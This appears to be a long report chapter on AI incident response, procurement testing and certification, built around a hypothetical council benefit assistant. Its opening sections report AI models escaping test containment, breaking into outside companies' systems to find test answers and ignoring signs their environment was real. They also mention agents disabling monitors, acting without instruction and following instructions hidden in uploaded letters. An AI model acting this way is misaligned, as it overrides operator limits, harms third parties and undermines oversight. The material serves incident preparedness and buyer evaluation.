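Several tests caused incidents in 2026, although frameworks treat testing mainly as a way to prevent them. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-written entry in a public incident monitor, summarises the best-known case. During an internal cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI models left their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. According to the entry, nobody lost customer data and both companies strengthened their safeguards.

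Other developers had similar incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google each confirmed a case too, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

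OpenAI published a 38-page account of its July incident. According to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026), the company worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, and documented its steps to prevent a repeat. The procedure was similar to the council's handling of the €600 complaint, where an outside party also helped establish what happened.

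It is less clear whether EU law required a report. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market and that the Article 55 duty relates to market access. On that reading, an unreleased model could harm an outside company during a test without triggering the duty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the Commission nevertheless wants OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices.

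### The ten key practices of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; make staff ready to respond |
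| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; check and protect the monitors themselves |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify the government; share information publicly |

The advice in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) reflects what went wrong that summer. Organisations should give agents only the access their task needs, tell them clearly where the task ends, and restrict their network connections to an approved list where possible. They should expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors frequently. They should also test the controls before relying on them, run drills, and open a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents.

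The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight, whether or not outsiders are harmed. The NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts". The difference matters for learning, because an agent that disables a monitor inside a sealed test environment has exposed a weakness even if nothing outside changes.

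The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose the benefit assistant can now fill in forms, and a log records that it tried to submit one without the resident's instruction but lacked permission. Nobody would complain, so the developer would learn of the attempt only through a near-miss report. If a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter had caused the attempt, the agencies would not regard it as a control incident, because an attacker had directed the agent, and the council would handle it as a security attack.

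Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do include affected parties in the reporting stage, but they wrote the guidance mainly for the organisations that run the agents. Because it is voluntary, a company whose systems an agent has entered can't make those organisations follow it.

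On 14 May, NIST held a workshop on incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and it examines gaps in preparedness and who is responsible for what. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity incident guidelines, improve evidence collection and information sharing, and clarify the duties of model developers, deployers and users. For the council, clarifying these duties would settle who has to act first when the supplier's model, the developer's software and the council's rules file may all have contributed to a wrong answer.

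NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned lines of work. One concerns attacks on AI, and the other concerns misuse and malfunction, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. An AI assistant that causes a few households to lose their housing benefit would be a low priority under that plan, so councils will still have to rely mostly on their own complaints desks to learn about such errors.

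## How buyers use testing guidance in procurement

A council has more influence over the developer before it signs a contract, when the developer still wants the sale, than after it has bought the product and is learning about errors from its complaints desk. Suppose a neighbouring town council is thinking of buying the benefit assistant, which the first council has used for a year.

The developer knows the software and the town knows its residents, so they need to work together to validate the product for the town. For instance, the developer doesn't know that a third of the town's enquiries are in the second language, or that many residents pick fruit and have incomes that change every month.

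In Govern 6 of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST recommends policies for risks from outside suppliers and a contingency plan in case a high-risk supplied system fails. Measure 2.5 calls for a record of how far test results apply beyond the conditions in which the technology was developed. A town buying an AI system can ask the developer for that record, but the framework has no guidance on what to write in a contract.

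### The Epic sepsis model

US hospitals learned in 2021 that a supplier's figures can differ greatly from a buyer's results. Epic, which sells patient-record software, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its own documents, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

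In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics, the group an early warning is meant to help.

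Some of the gap may have arisen because Epic developed the model with a definition of sepsis based on billing codes, while the Michigan researchers also used clinical criteria. Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital has to do before it uses the model. If Epic was right, each hospital had a further reason to run its own trial, because a hospital couldn't tell from Epic's published figures how the model would perform before or after local tuning.

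Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's performance varied among nine hospitals in a single network. Kamran and colleagues (2024), again at Michigan, found that the model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The figure was 53% when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability therefore came from the actions of doctors who already suspected an infection.

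A weak predictor can still be useful in some settings. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients at a hospital in Cleveland, sending alerts from Epic's model to doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without them. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had reworked the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

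### Writing the requirements and reading the vendor's report

The White House Office of Management and Budget has published a detailed guide to buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025). The memorandum binds only federal agencies, but the town could follow the same steps.

The town first forms a small team of benefits, purchasing, IT and legal staff, who list the risks they foresee and then write the requirements. OMB strongly encourages agencies to describe the result they want and leave the method to the vendors. "Residents who ask about a deadline know the last safe day to post the form" is a better requirement than "answers contain at most 80 words", because the town can check it directly and the developer can choose how to meet it.

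OMB also wants agencies to state in the request for bids which documents vendors must supply. The town asks for the developer's test report, which gives the assistant's score as 492 out of 500. The table applies Marks's four questions to that report.

| Marks's question | The developer's answer | What the town still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| What were you trying to learn? | Whether the assistant applies the national benefit rules correctly | Whether residents act correctly on its answers |
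| Why did you choose these measurements? | Benefits officers can mark an answer right or wrong in three minutes | How many of the errors would cost a resident money |
| What assumptions or limitations affected the results? | The questions match the first council's enquiries, and 40 of the 500 are in the second language | How the assistant will do in a town where a third of enquiries are in that language |
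| What didn't you test? | Incomes that change every month | Whether fruit pickers will get the right answer |

The town can partly fill the third gap by using the report's separate scores for the two languages, 99.3% and 87.5%. With a third of enquiries in the second language, the assistant's expected accuracy would be about 95% instead of 98.4%. This figure is uncertain because the 87.5% score comes from 35 correct answers out of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 96%. The town's overall accuracy could therefore be as low as 91%.

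The fourth gap needs new tests. The developer could run them, but the town's officers would have to describe the cases, since they know what a picker's payslips look like in August.

### A trial on the town's own cases

OMB requires federal agencies to test the products vendors offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". It also recommends demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on the agency's own network.

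Suppose two vendors bid. The town's officers write 300 cases based on recent enquiries, with invented names, and put each case to both products. The benefit assistant answers 288 correctly and its rival 279. There are 273 cases that both products get right and six that both get wrong. Of the other 21, the assistant alone gets 15 right and the rival alone gets six. If the products were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so the town has only weak evidence that the assistant is more accurate.

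The officers then read the errors. Five of the assistant's 12 wrong answers would have discouraged an eligible resident from applying. None of the rival's 21 wrong answers would have done so, though several sent people to the wrong office. The town might sensibly prefer the rival, or ask the assistant's developer to correct the fault and submit the assistant for a second test with new cases.

OMB says the data for an independent evaluation should resemble real use as closely as possible and should not be accessible to the vendor. It is hard to keep the data from the vendor when the product runs on the vendor's computers, because the vendor can read the test cases in its logs as soon as the town sends them. The contract can forbid the vendor to keep or study the test cases, but the town can't easily check that the vendor complies. It is safer to use each set of test cases for only one decision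 and write new ones for the next.

### Acceptance criteria

The trial helps the town choose a product. An acceptance test then determines whether the installed version is good enough to pay for. The town should write its criteria into the contract before the test and make part of the payment depend on meeting them. For instance, it could hold back 30% of the first year's fee until the assistant answers at least 285 of 300 new cases correctly without wrongly discouraging any eligible resident.

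The pass mark should allow for luck. The table gives the chance that a product gets 285 or more of the 300 cases right.

| True accuracy on the town's enquiries | Chance of reaching 285 |
|---|---|
| 97% | About 98% |
| 95% | About 57% |
| 93% | About 10% |

The pass mark of 285 is 95% of the 300 cases, but a product with a true accuracy of exactly 95% would fail four times in ten. If the town needs 95%, a developer who wants to be paid on time should aim for about 97%. The town must also accept that a product slightly below 95% may pass. The condition on discouraging answers is only a basic safeguard, because one clean run of 300 cases can't show that the rate is as low as the first council's limit of 1 in 750.

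### Contract terms

Many later disputes will be about matters the test didn't cover, such as an update or a lost export file. OMB requires federal agencies to use some terms and encourages them to use others.

| Subject | OMB's rule for federal agencies | What the town could write |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Compulsory: the vendor gives the agency the access and time it needs for its own evaluation | The town may test the live version every quarter |
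| The vendor's own tests | Compulsory: the contract describes them, and the agency may share the results internally | The town may also share results with other councils |
| Training on data | Compulsory: no training of commercial models on non-public agency data without the agency's consent | The ban covers residents' conversations and test cases |
| Updates | Encouraged: new versions meet set standards, and the vendor restores the old version if they fail | 14 days' notice of a new model, and a right to keep the old one for 60 days |
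| New features | For agencies to consider: notice before the vendor adds them | No new feature without the town's written agreement |
| Incidents | Not in OMB's list of terms | Notice within 24 hours of any fault that may have misled residents |
| Exit | Compulsory: protection against becoming dependent on one vendor | Conversations, rules and test records in an open format, and three months' help |

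OMB allows the vendor to run the tests when this is most appropriate. The agency must then watch closely and obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them, if practicable. The town has no expert on database attacks, so it could have the vendor test for those while its own officers keep marking the benefit questions.

The developer may be unable to promise 60 days with the old model because its supplier could withdraw that model sooner. The town should ask to see the notice period in the developer's contract with the supplier. If that period is 30 days, a 60-day clause would let the town claim damages but would not keep the assistant working. Arranging for advisers to take over, as NIST's contingency advice implies, would help residents more.

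After signing, the town reviews the purchase periodically. OMB wants agencies to compare a product's effectiveness with its risks and running costs, and to decide in advance what would make them stop using it. The town might repeat the trial each spring and agree beforehand to end the contract if advisers have to correct more than one answer in ten. It should also practise leaving once by asking for the export file and opening it, or it may find out in the last month that no other vendor's software can read the file.

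### The federal rules in December 2026

Four instruments govern how US federal agencies buy and use these products.

| Instrument | Main subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (3 April 2025) | How agencies use AI | In force. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses |
| M-25-22 (3 April 2025) | How agencies buy AI | In force for bids requested since 30 September 2025, and for contracts renewed or extended since then |
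| M-26-04 (11 December 2025) | Bias in large language models (LLMs) | In force |
| General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause | Government data in LLM products | In force since 19 October 2026 as a temporary departure from GSA's regulation |

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing. It presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding requests for critical federal benefits. A version of the assistant that judged eligibility for a federal housing agency's caseworkers would almost certainly qualify. A version that only explained the rules might not, because the agency would not base decisions on it, although an eligible resident could still rely on it and give up.

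An agency must follow seven minimum practices for a high-impact use. It must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight, offer people a human review and appeal where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. An agency that doesn't comply must safely stop using the AI function.

Someone within the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. The person who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and then sign. The agency then has a named person to hold responsible, which a test score alone would not provide.

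Agencies that can't see a product's code or data still have to test it. M-25-21 lets them either query the service and study its answers or send test data to the vendor and get the results back. Sending test data to the vendor conflicts with the advice in M-25-22 to keep evaluation data from the vendor, so agencies should query the service when they can.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors had trouble working out when in a purchase to assess risks and impacts, because the AI guidance applies in addition to the ordinary purchasing rules. Under the two April memoranda, the agency makes an initial judgement on whether a use is high-impact when it writes the requirements, looks for new risks before it chooses a vendor, and completes the impact assessment before deployment.

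### Waivers, determinations and pilots

An agency can avoid some or all of the minimum practices in three ways. Each has different conditions and involves the agency's chief AI officer.

| Route | Condition | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Determination that a listed use isn't high-impact | An official explains in writing why the use doesn't meet the definition | Public summary |
| Waiver of one or more practices | Following the practice would increase overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | Report to OMB within 30 days, public summary, renewed certification each year |
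| Pilot | Limited scale and duration, certified by the chief AI officer | Central record within the agency |

The officer must base a waiver on a written risk assessment of the specific system and its setting, and can't delegate the decision. Suppose a hurricane destroys thousands of homes and an agency wants to use AI to translate aid applications from a language it has no test questions for. Waiving pre-deployment testing for a few weeks might be justified, since waiting could leave families without shelter. An agency that just wanted to launch the assistant before a busy month would have a much weaker case.

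Pilots are easier to justify. People who encounter the AI should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. But OMB doesn't say how large or long a "limited" pilot may be. An agency could run one in a single city for a year without publishing anything about it. A buyer can reduce this risk by writing an end date and a maximum number of users into the contract.

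### M-26-04 and vendors' evidence about bias

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 executive order that calls for LLMs with reliable outputs free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the memorandum required vendors to document and disclose information, and directed agencies to revise their purchasing policies. In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued instructions to its contracting officers in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

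Hickok (2026) objects that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinizes existing contracts only weakly. Self-evaluation is a particularly serious problem when testing for bias, because the vendor can choose both the questions and the definition of a neutral answer. An agency could use its power under M-25-22 to run its own test, but it would still need marking rules that people of different political views could agree on. These are much harder to write than rules for marking an answer about a benefit deadline.

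### The GSA contract clause

GSA, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, turned some of these policies into a standard contract clause. It published a draft in March 2026 and a revision in June. In *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Will (2026) reports that GSA then issued the clause as a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

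The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't apply to LLMs that contractors use only internally. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor, which matters to a small agency that would otherwise have to accept the vendor's published terms.

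The clause lets the government run automated assessments of the LLM and suspend its use at any time. The June draft would have allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the performance problem. A contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It has seven days to report any material change that makes the outputs more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse, or that weakens safeguards.

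About 230 eligible residents use the first council's assistant each week, so that many could get advice from a worse version in the seven days before the council heard about it. Notice also depends on the vendor knowing that a change made the product worse. A new model that did better on average but worse on irregular incomes might trigger no notice, because the vendor had never tested irregular incomes. The town's own clause, which requires 14 days' notice of every new model, would avoid both problems, but the town would have more notices to read.

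GSA's final clause also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and weakened a promise that a buyer might want to test, now asking contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have the LLM prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A test that found many false answers would therefore not be enough to prove a breach, since the contractor could show that it had tried. The government can assess bias, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", but vendors can't prepare for criteria they haven't seen. An agency that wants an enforceable standard should also write its pass marks into the order.

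Vendors also objected to parts of the drafts. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden. It thought the duties that contractors had to pass down were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. These developers publish a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to use, and may have no contract with the companies that use them. GSA later restricted the passed-down duties to subcontractors that handle government data. It also capped a contractor's liability for removal costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

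Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice. A formal rulemaking with public comments is due to follow, so the wording may change again.

### Instruments for other buyers

City councils can't use the federal clause as it stands, but several groups have written material they can adapt. A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its EU model contractual AI clauses in 2025, with one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. IEEE 3119-2025 is a voluntary standard on the process of buying AI, from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies that the city of San José helped start in 2023, offers a fact sheet for vendors to complete.

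| | EU model clauses | IEEE 3119 | GovAI fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Text to attach to a contract | A process for staff to follow | A form for the vendor |
| When it helps most | Negotiation | The whole purchase | Comparing bids |
| What it adds on testing | Duties on accuracy, documentation and audits, modelled on the AI Act | Guidance on evaluating vendors and their products | Performance measures, test data and conditions in which the product works poorly |
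| What the buyer must supply | Acceptance criteria, payment and liability terms | The tests and the contract wording | Any check on whether the answers are true |

The EU clauses would be the most useful to the town once it has chosen a product, because they turn general duties into obligations a court can enforce. But their drafters left acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a council that relied on the clauses alone could have a right to audit the assistant without an agreed way to reject it.

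The fact sheet takes the least effort. If the developer had completed one for the assistant, the town might have learned on the first day that only 40 test questions were in the second language. But the form depends on the vendor's honesty and knowledge. Epic could have truthfully entered an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 on it, and a hospital would have needed its own records to find that the figure didn't apply there. Some buyers also ask bidders for a certificate, which can supplement these documents but doesn't replace a trial.

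### Small buyers, small vendors and shared testing

A full evaluation may be too expensive for a small buyer. If the town's officers need 400 hours to write cases, run the trial and mark the answers, and an hour of their time costs €40, the evaluation costs €16,000. If the vendor charges €30,000 a year for the assistant, that is more than half the annual fee. The town might then skip the trial and trust the vendor's report, or refuse to buy a product that would have helped its residents.

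Questionnaires also take up vendors' time. If 20 councils each send the developer a different questionnaire that takes 40 hours to complete, its staff will spend 800 hours on them. A large company can employ people for this, but a small one may stop bidding, which leaves councils with fewer products to choose from and more dependent on the big suppliers. A common form could reduce the work to 140 hours, with 40 for the form and perhaps five for questions from each council.

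Besides sharing test questions, the councils could share the testing itself. Suppose a joint evaluation of the national rules, security and general usability costs €30,000, and each council spends €4,000 on a trial with its own cases. The total for 20 councils is €110,000, or €5,500 each, compared with €320,000 if each ran a full evaluation. The saving would be smaller if the councils used different versions of the product or updated them at different times, because some of the joint results would no longer apply.

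Joint testing concentrates risk, because if the evaluators forget to include fruit pickers, all 20 councils will miss the fault. The first council also shouldn't lead the evaluation alone, because its managers have already bought the assistant and might want to hear that they chose well. Two councils that haven't bought it could choose the questions, while the first council supplies its complaints and monitoring records.

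Councils should insist on a right to exchange test results, including bad ones, with other public buyers. M-25-22 protects an agency's right to disclose test results internally, which would not help a neighbouring buyer, and the collection of purchasing tools that OMB told GSA to build is open only to federal executive agencies. A developer may fairly ask councils to remove security details that an attacker could use and to let it respond before they circulate a report.

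The local trial is the part to keep when money is short. The sepsis model performed differently even among hospitals in the same network, so 19 satisfied councils would not be enough to show that the assistant suits the town. With €4,000, the town can pay for 100 hours of its officers' time. It would do best to spend most of those hours testing the assistant in the second language and on incomes that change every month, where the developer's report is least useful.

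## What certificates and conformity assessments show

A vendor bidding for the town's contract may attach a certificate to its offer. People use "certified" for four different documents, and a buyer can draw a different conclusion from each.

### Four documents that people call certification

| Document | What someone examines | Who examines it | How often | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
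| Management-system certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation runs its AI work | A certification body, which the organisation pays | A visit every year and a full audit every three years | The organisation had working procedures within the certificate's scope |
| Product certificate | One product, against a list of requirements | A certification body, often using a laboratory's results | Depends on the scheme | The product met those requirements at the time |
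| Test report | One version of a product, on specified tests | A laboratory | Once | That version got those results on those tests |
| Developer's declaration | Whatever the law or the developer's own policy requires | The developer | Before release and after major changes | The developer takes responsibility for the claim |

A laboratory can report that the benefit assistant answered 492 of 500 questions correctly without judging whether that is good enough. A product certifier has to judge this, because it compares the results with a requirement. A declaration has no outside check behind it, but under the AI Act, a provider that signs one assumes responsibility for the system's compliance.

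Any consultancy can issue its own certificates. Most countries therefore have an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, that checks whether certifiers and laboratories are competent and impartial. The town should confirm that an accredited body issued the vendor's certificate, then read its scope, which may cover only one office or one product line.

### How an ISO/IEC 42001 audit works

If the assistant's developer applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The audit begins with two stages.

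In stage 1, the auditors read the developer's AI policy, its risk assessments and its statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out. They also check that the developer is ready for stage 2, for example by asking whether it has done an internal audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and compare the developer's records with the commitments in those documents. If the developer's procedure requires a regression test on every update, the auditors ask to see the results.

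The auditors record any gap as a nonconformity. If one update went out without its test because an engineer was on holiday, they would probably call the nonconformity minor and accept a plan to correct it. If nobody had run the test all year, it would be major, and the developer would have to show the certifier that it had fixed the problem before receiving a certificate. People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision on whether to grant the certificate.

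Auditors can't read everything, so they take samples. The developer updates the assistant every week, which produces about 50 update records a year. If it skipped the regression test on ten of those updates and the auditors pull five records at random, they have a 69% chance of finding at least one skipped test. If it skipped the test only twice, the chance is 19%. A clean audit is therefore fair evidence against a widespread failure but weak evidence against an occasional one. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the audit report to include a warning that the auditors relied on sampling.

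The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which is shorter than the first audit and covers matters such as complaints, internal audits and the correction of earlier nonconformities. A full recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

An experienced information security auditor may be good at checking who can open a database but not think to ask whether engineers tuned an AI assistant on the questions used to test it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses this by adding requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001.

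The added requirements are meant to support the "competence, consistency and reliability" of certifiers, according to the IEC (2025) abstract. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists ethics, data quality, risk and transparency among the difficulties particular to AI.

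ISO/IEC 42001 had been published 19 months earlier, and companies including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic had already obtained certificates. A buyer who sees a certificate from that period can ask whether the certifier has since moved to the new requirements. Even under those requirements, the certifier audits a management system, so its staff do not have to ask the assistant any questions.

### A certified developer with a faulty assistant

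The developer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be sound even if the assistant wrongly tells 2% of eligible residents that they don't qualify for housing benefit.

Under the standard, the developer chooses its own release criteria. If it required 95% of test questions to be answered correctly, and the assistant scored 98.4%, the auditors would find that the developer had set a criterion and tested the assistant, and that the assistant had passed. They would have no reason to re-mark the 500 answers. They might well ask why the criteria ignored wrong refusals, particularly if the developer's risk assessment listed them, but the standard sets no maximum rate for them.

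The auditors may also never have looked at the assistant. If the developer has 12 AI products and the auditors pick three at random on each visit, the chance that they miss the assistant at the first audit and both surveillance visits is 42% (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). In practice, auditors tend to choose riskier products, which should make them more likely to examine the assistant. Some faults also arise outside the developer's organisation, such as when a council forgets to update its rules file.

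ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certified organisation to put the certifier's mark on a product, or to use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A vendor that describes its AI assistant as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure is therefore making a claim that its certificate doesn't support.

Wrong answers count against the certificate if they expose a management failure. If 30 residents had complained about wrong refusals and the developer had investigated none of them, it would have broken its own procedure for correcting problems. The town could report this to the certifier, which must have a process for complaints about the organisations it certifies and can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

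### Conformity assessment in the EU

The AI Act's conformity assessment follows a different route for different systems.

| System | Route | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Provider chooses internal control or a notified body | Optional |
| Other biometric systems listed in Annex III | Notified body | Yes |
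| All other Annex III uses, such as hiring and public benefits | Internal control | No |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in that product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Depends on that law |

A notified body is an organisation designated by a national government to assess products. Under internal control, the provider assesses itself. The developer of a high-risk benefit assistant would check that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, examine its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and confirm that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the system in an EU database.

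On the assistant, the CE marking would stand for the developer's own declaration. A buyer who knows the marking from medical devices could mistake it for more than that. If a notified body has taken part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking, so the town can tell the two cases apart.

The technical documentation supports the declaration. Annex IV of the Act requires it to cover the system's purpose and design, data, human oversight, risk management and monitoring plan. It must also contain the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the authorities on request. The town has no right to see the file, but it would receive the instructions for use, which must state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested the system. If the town also wants the signed reports,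 it should ask for them in the contract.

A notified body reads the provider's technical file, can ask for access to the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product under Annex I. The body also periodically audits whether the provider maintains its quality system.

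The European Union's July 2026 amendments ease several parts of this process. Small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, may provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. Notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may also assess the AI in them under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That is about six months before the duties for those products begin, so manufacturers could face a queue if many bodies apply late.

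The amendments also help a council that becomes the provider of a modified system, since it would need to carry out its own conformity assessment of a product that someone else built. The original developer must now provide enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. This duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. A single sentence in the terms of sale might be enough, so a council should check for one before it uses the assistant for a new purpose.

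### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without defining one. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

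A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. An authority that challenged the assistant's developer would then have to show that the developer did not comply. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to justify it.

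The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and they are late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make them available by the last quarter of 2026. These include a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only standard that has clearly completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. It was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, which reported on the Commission's 19 October announcement.

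EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17, which requires providers to have procedures for testing before, during and after development and to specify how often they test. The standard changes less for a buyer than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in claiming that it "changes everything". A developer that follows EN 18286 benefits from a presumption about its procedures, but that presumption does not cover the accuracy of the assistant's answers. Accuracy, robustness and risk management each have a separate standard.

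The gap affects manufacturers that want to avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer applies harmonised standards. The amended AI Act preserves that option only if such standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, including data, accuracy and human oversight, so EN 18286 alone isn't enough. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the July amendments as mostly cosmetic and argues that they only gained the EU more time. The criticism is largely fair on standards, although the drafters lacked time more than anything else.

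An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity under the Act. The Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a new standard. BSI, which sells certification, made a similar point to clients in July. Its comparison (BSI, 2026) found nothing in ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 42001 that matches the Article 17 requirement for a compliance strategy covering conformity assessment. A certified developer can reuse many of its records but will have to fill the gaps.

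Because authorities must disprove conformity, the people who write the standards have considerable influence over what the law means in practice. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant questioned the transparency rules that apply to CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. The Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Consumer groups and trade unions take part alongside companies. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and a delegation from Europe's trade unions attended the committee's meeting in November 2025.

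### Schemes that test the product

Some newer schemes give buyers an outside assessment of the product itself. One is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, launched in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some concern policies and paperwork, as in ISO/IEC 42001, but others require outside testers to try to make the agent reveal data, produce harmful or invented answers, and take actions it should not take in other software. The certificate lasts a year, and the testers repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

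Testers of a version of the benefit assistant that fills in forms might hide an instruction in a letter that a resident uploads and check whether the assistant follows it. From a good result, the town would learn something about the product that it could not learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. But general tests for invented answers would not show whether the assistant gets the rules on lodgers right. And if the developer updated the assistant weekly, it would release about 13 versions between rounds of tests.

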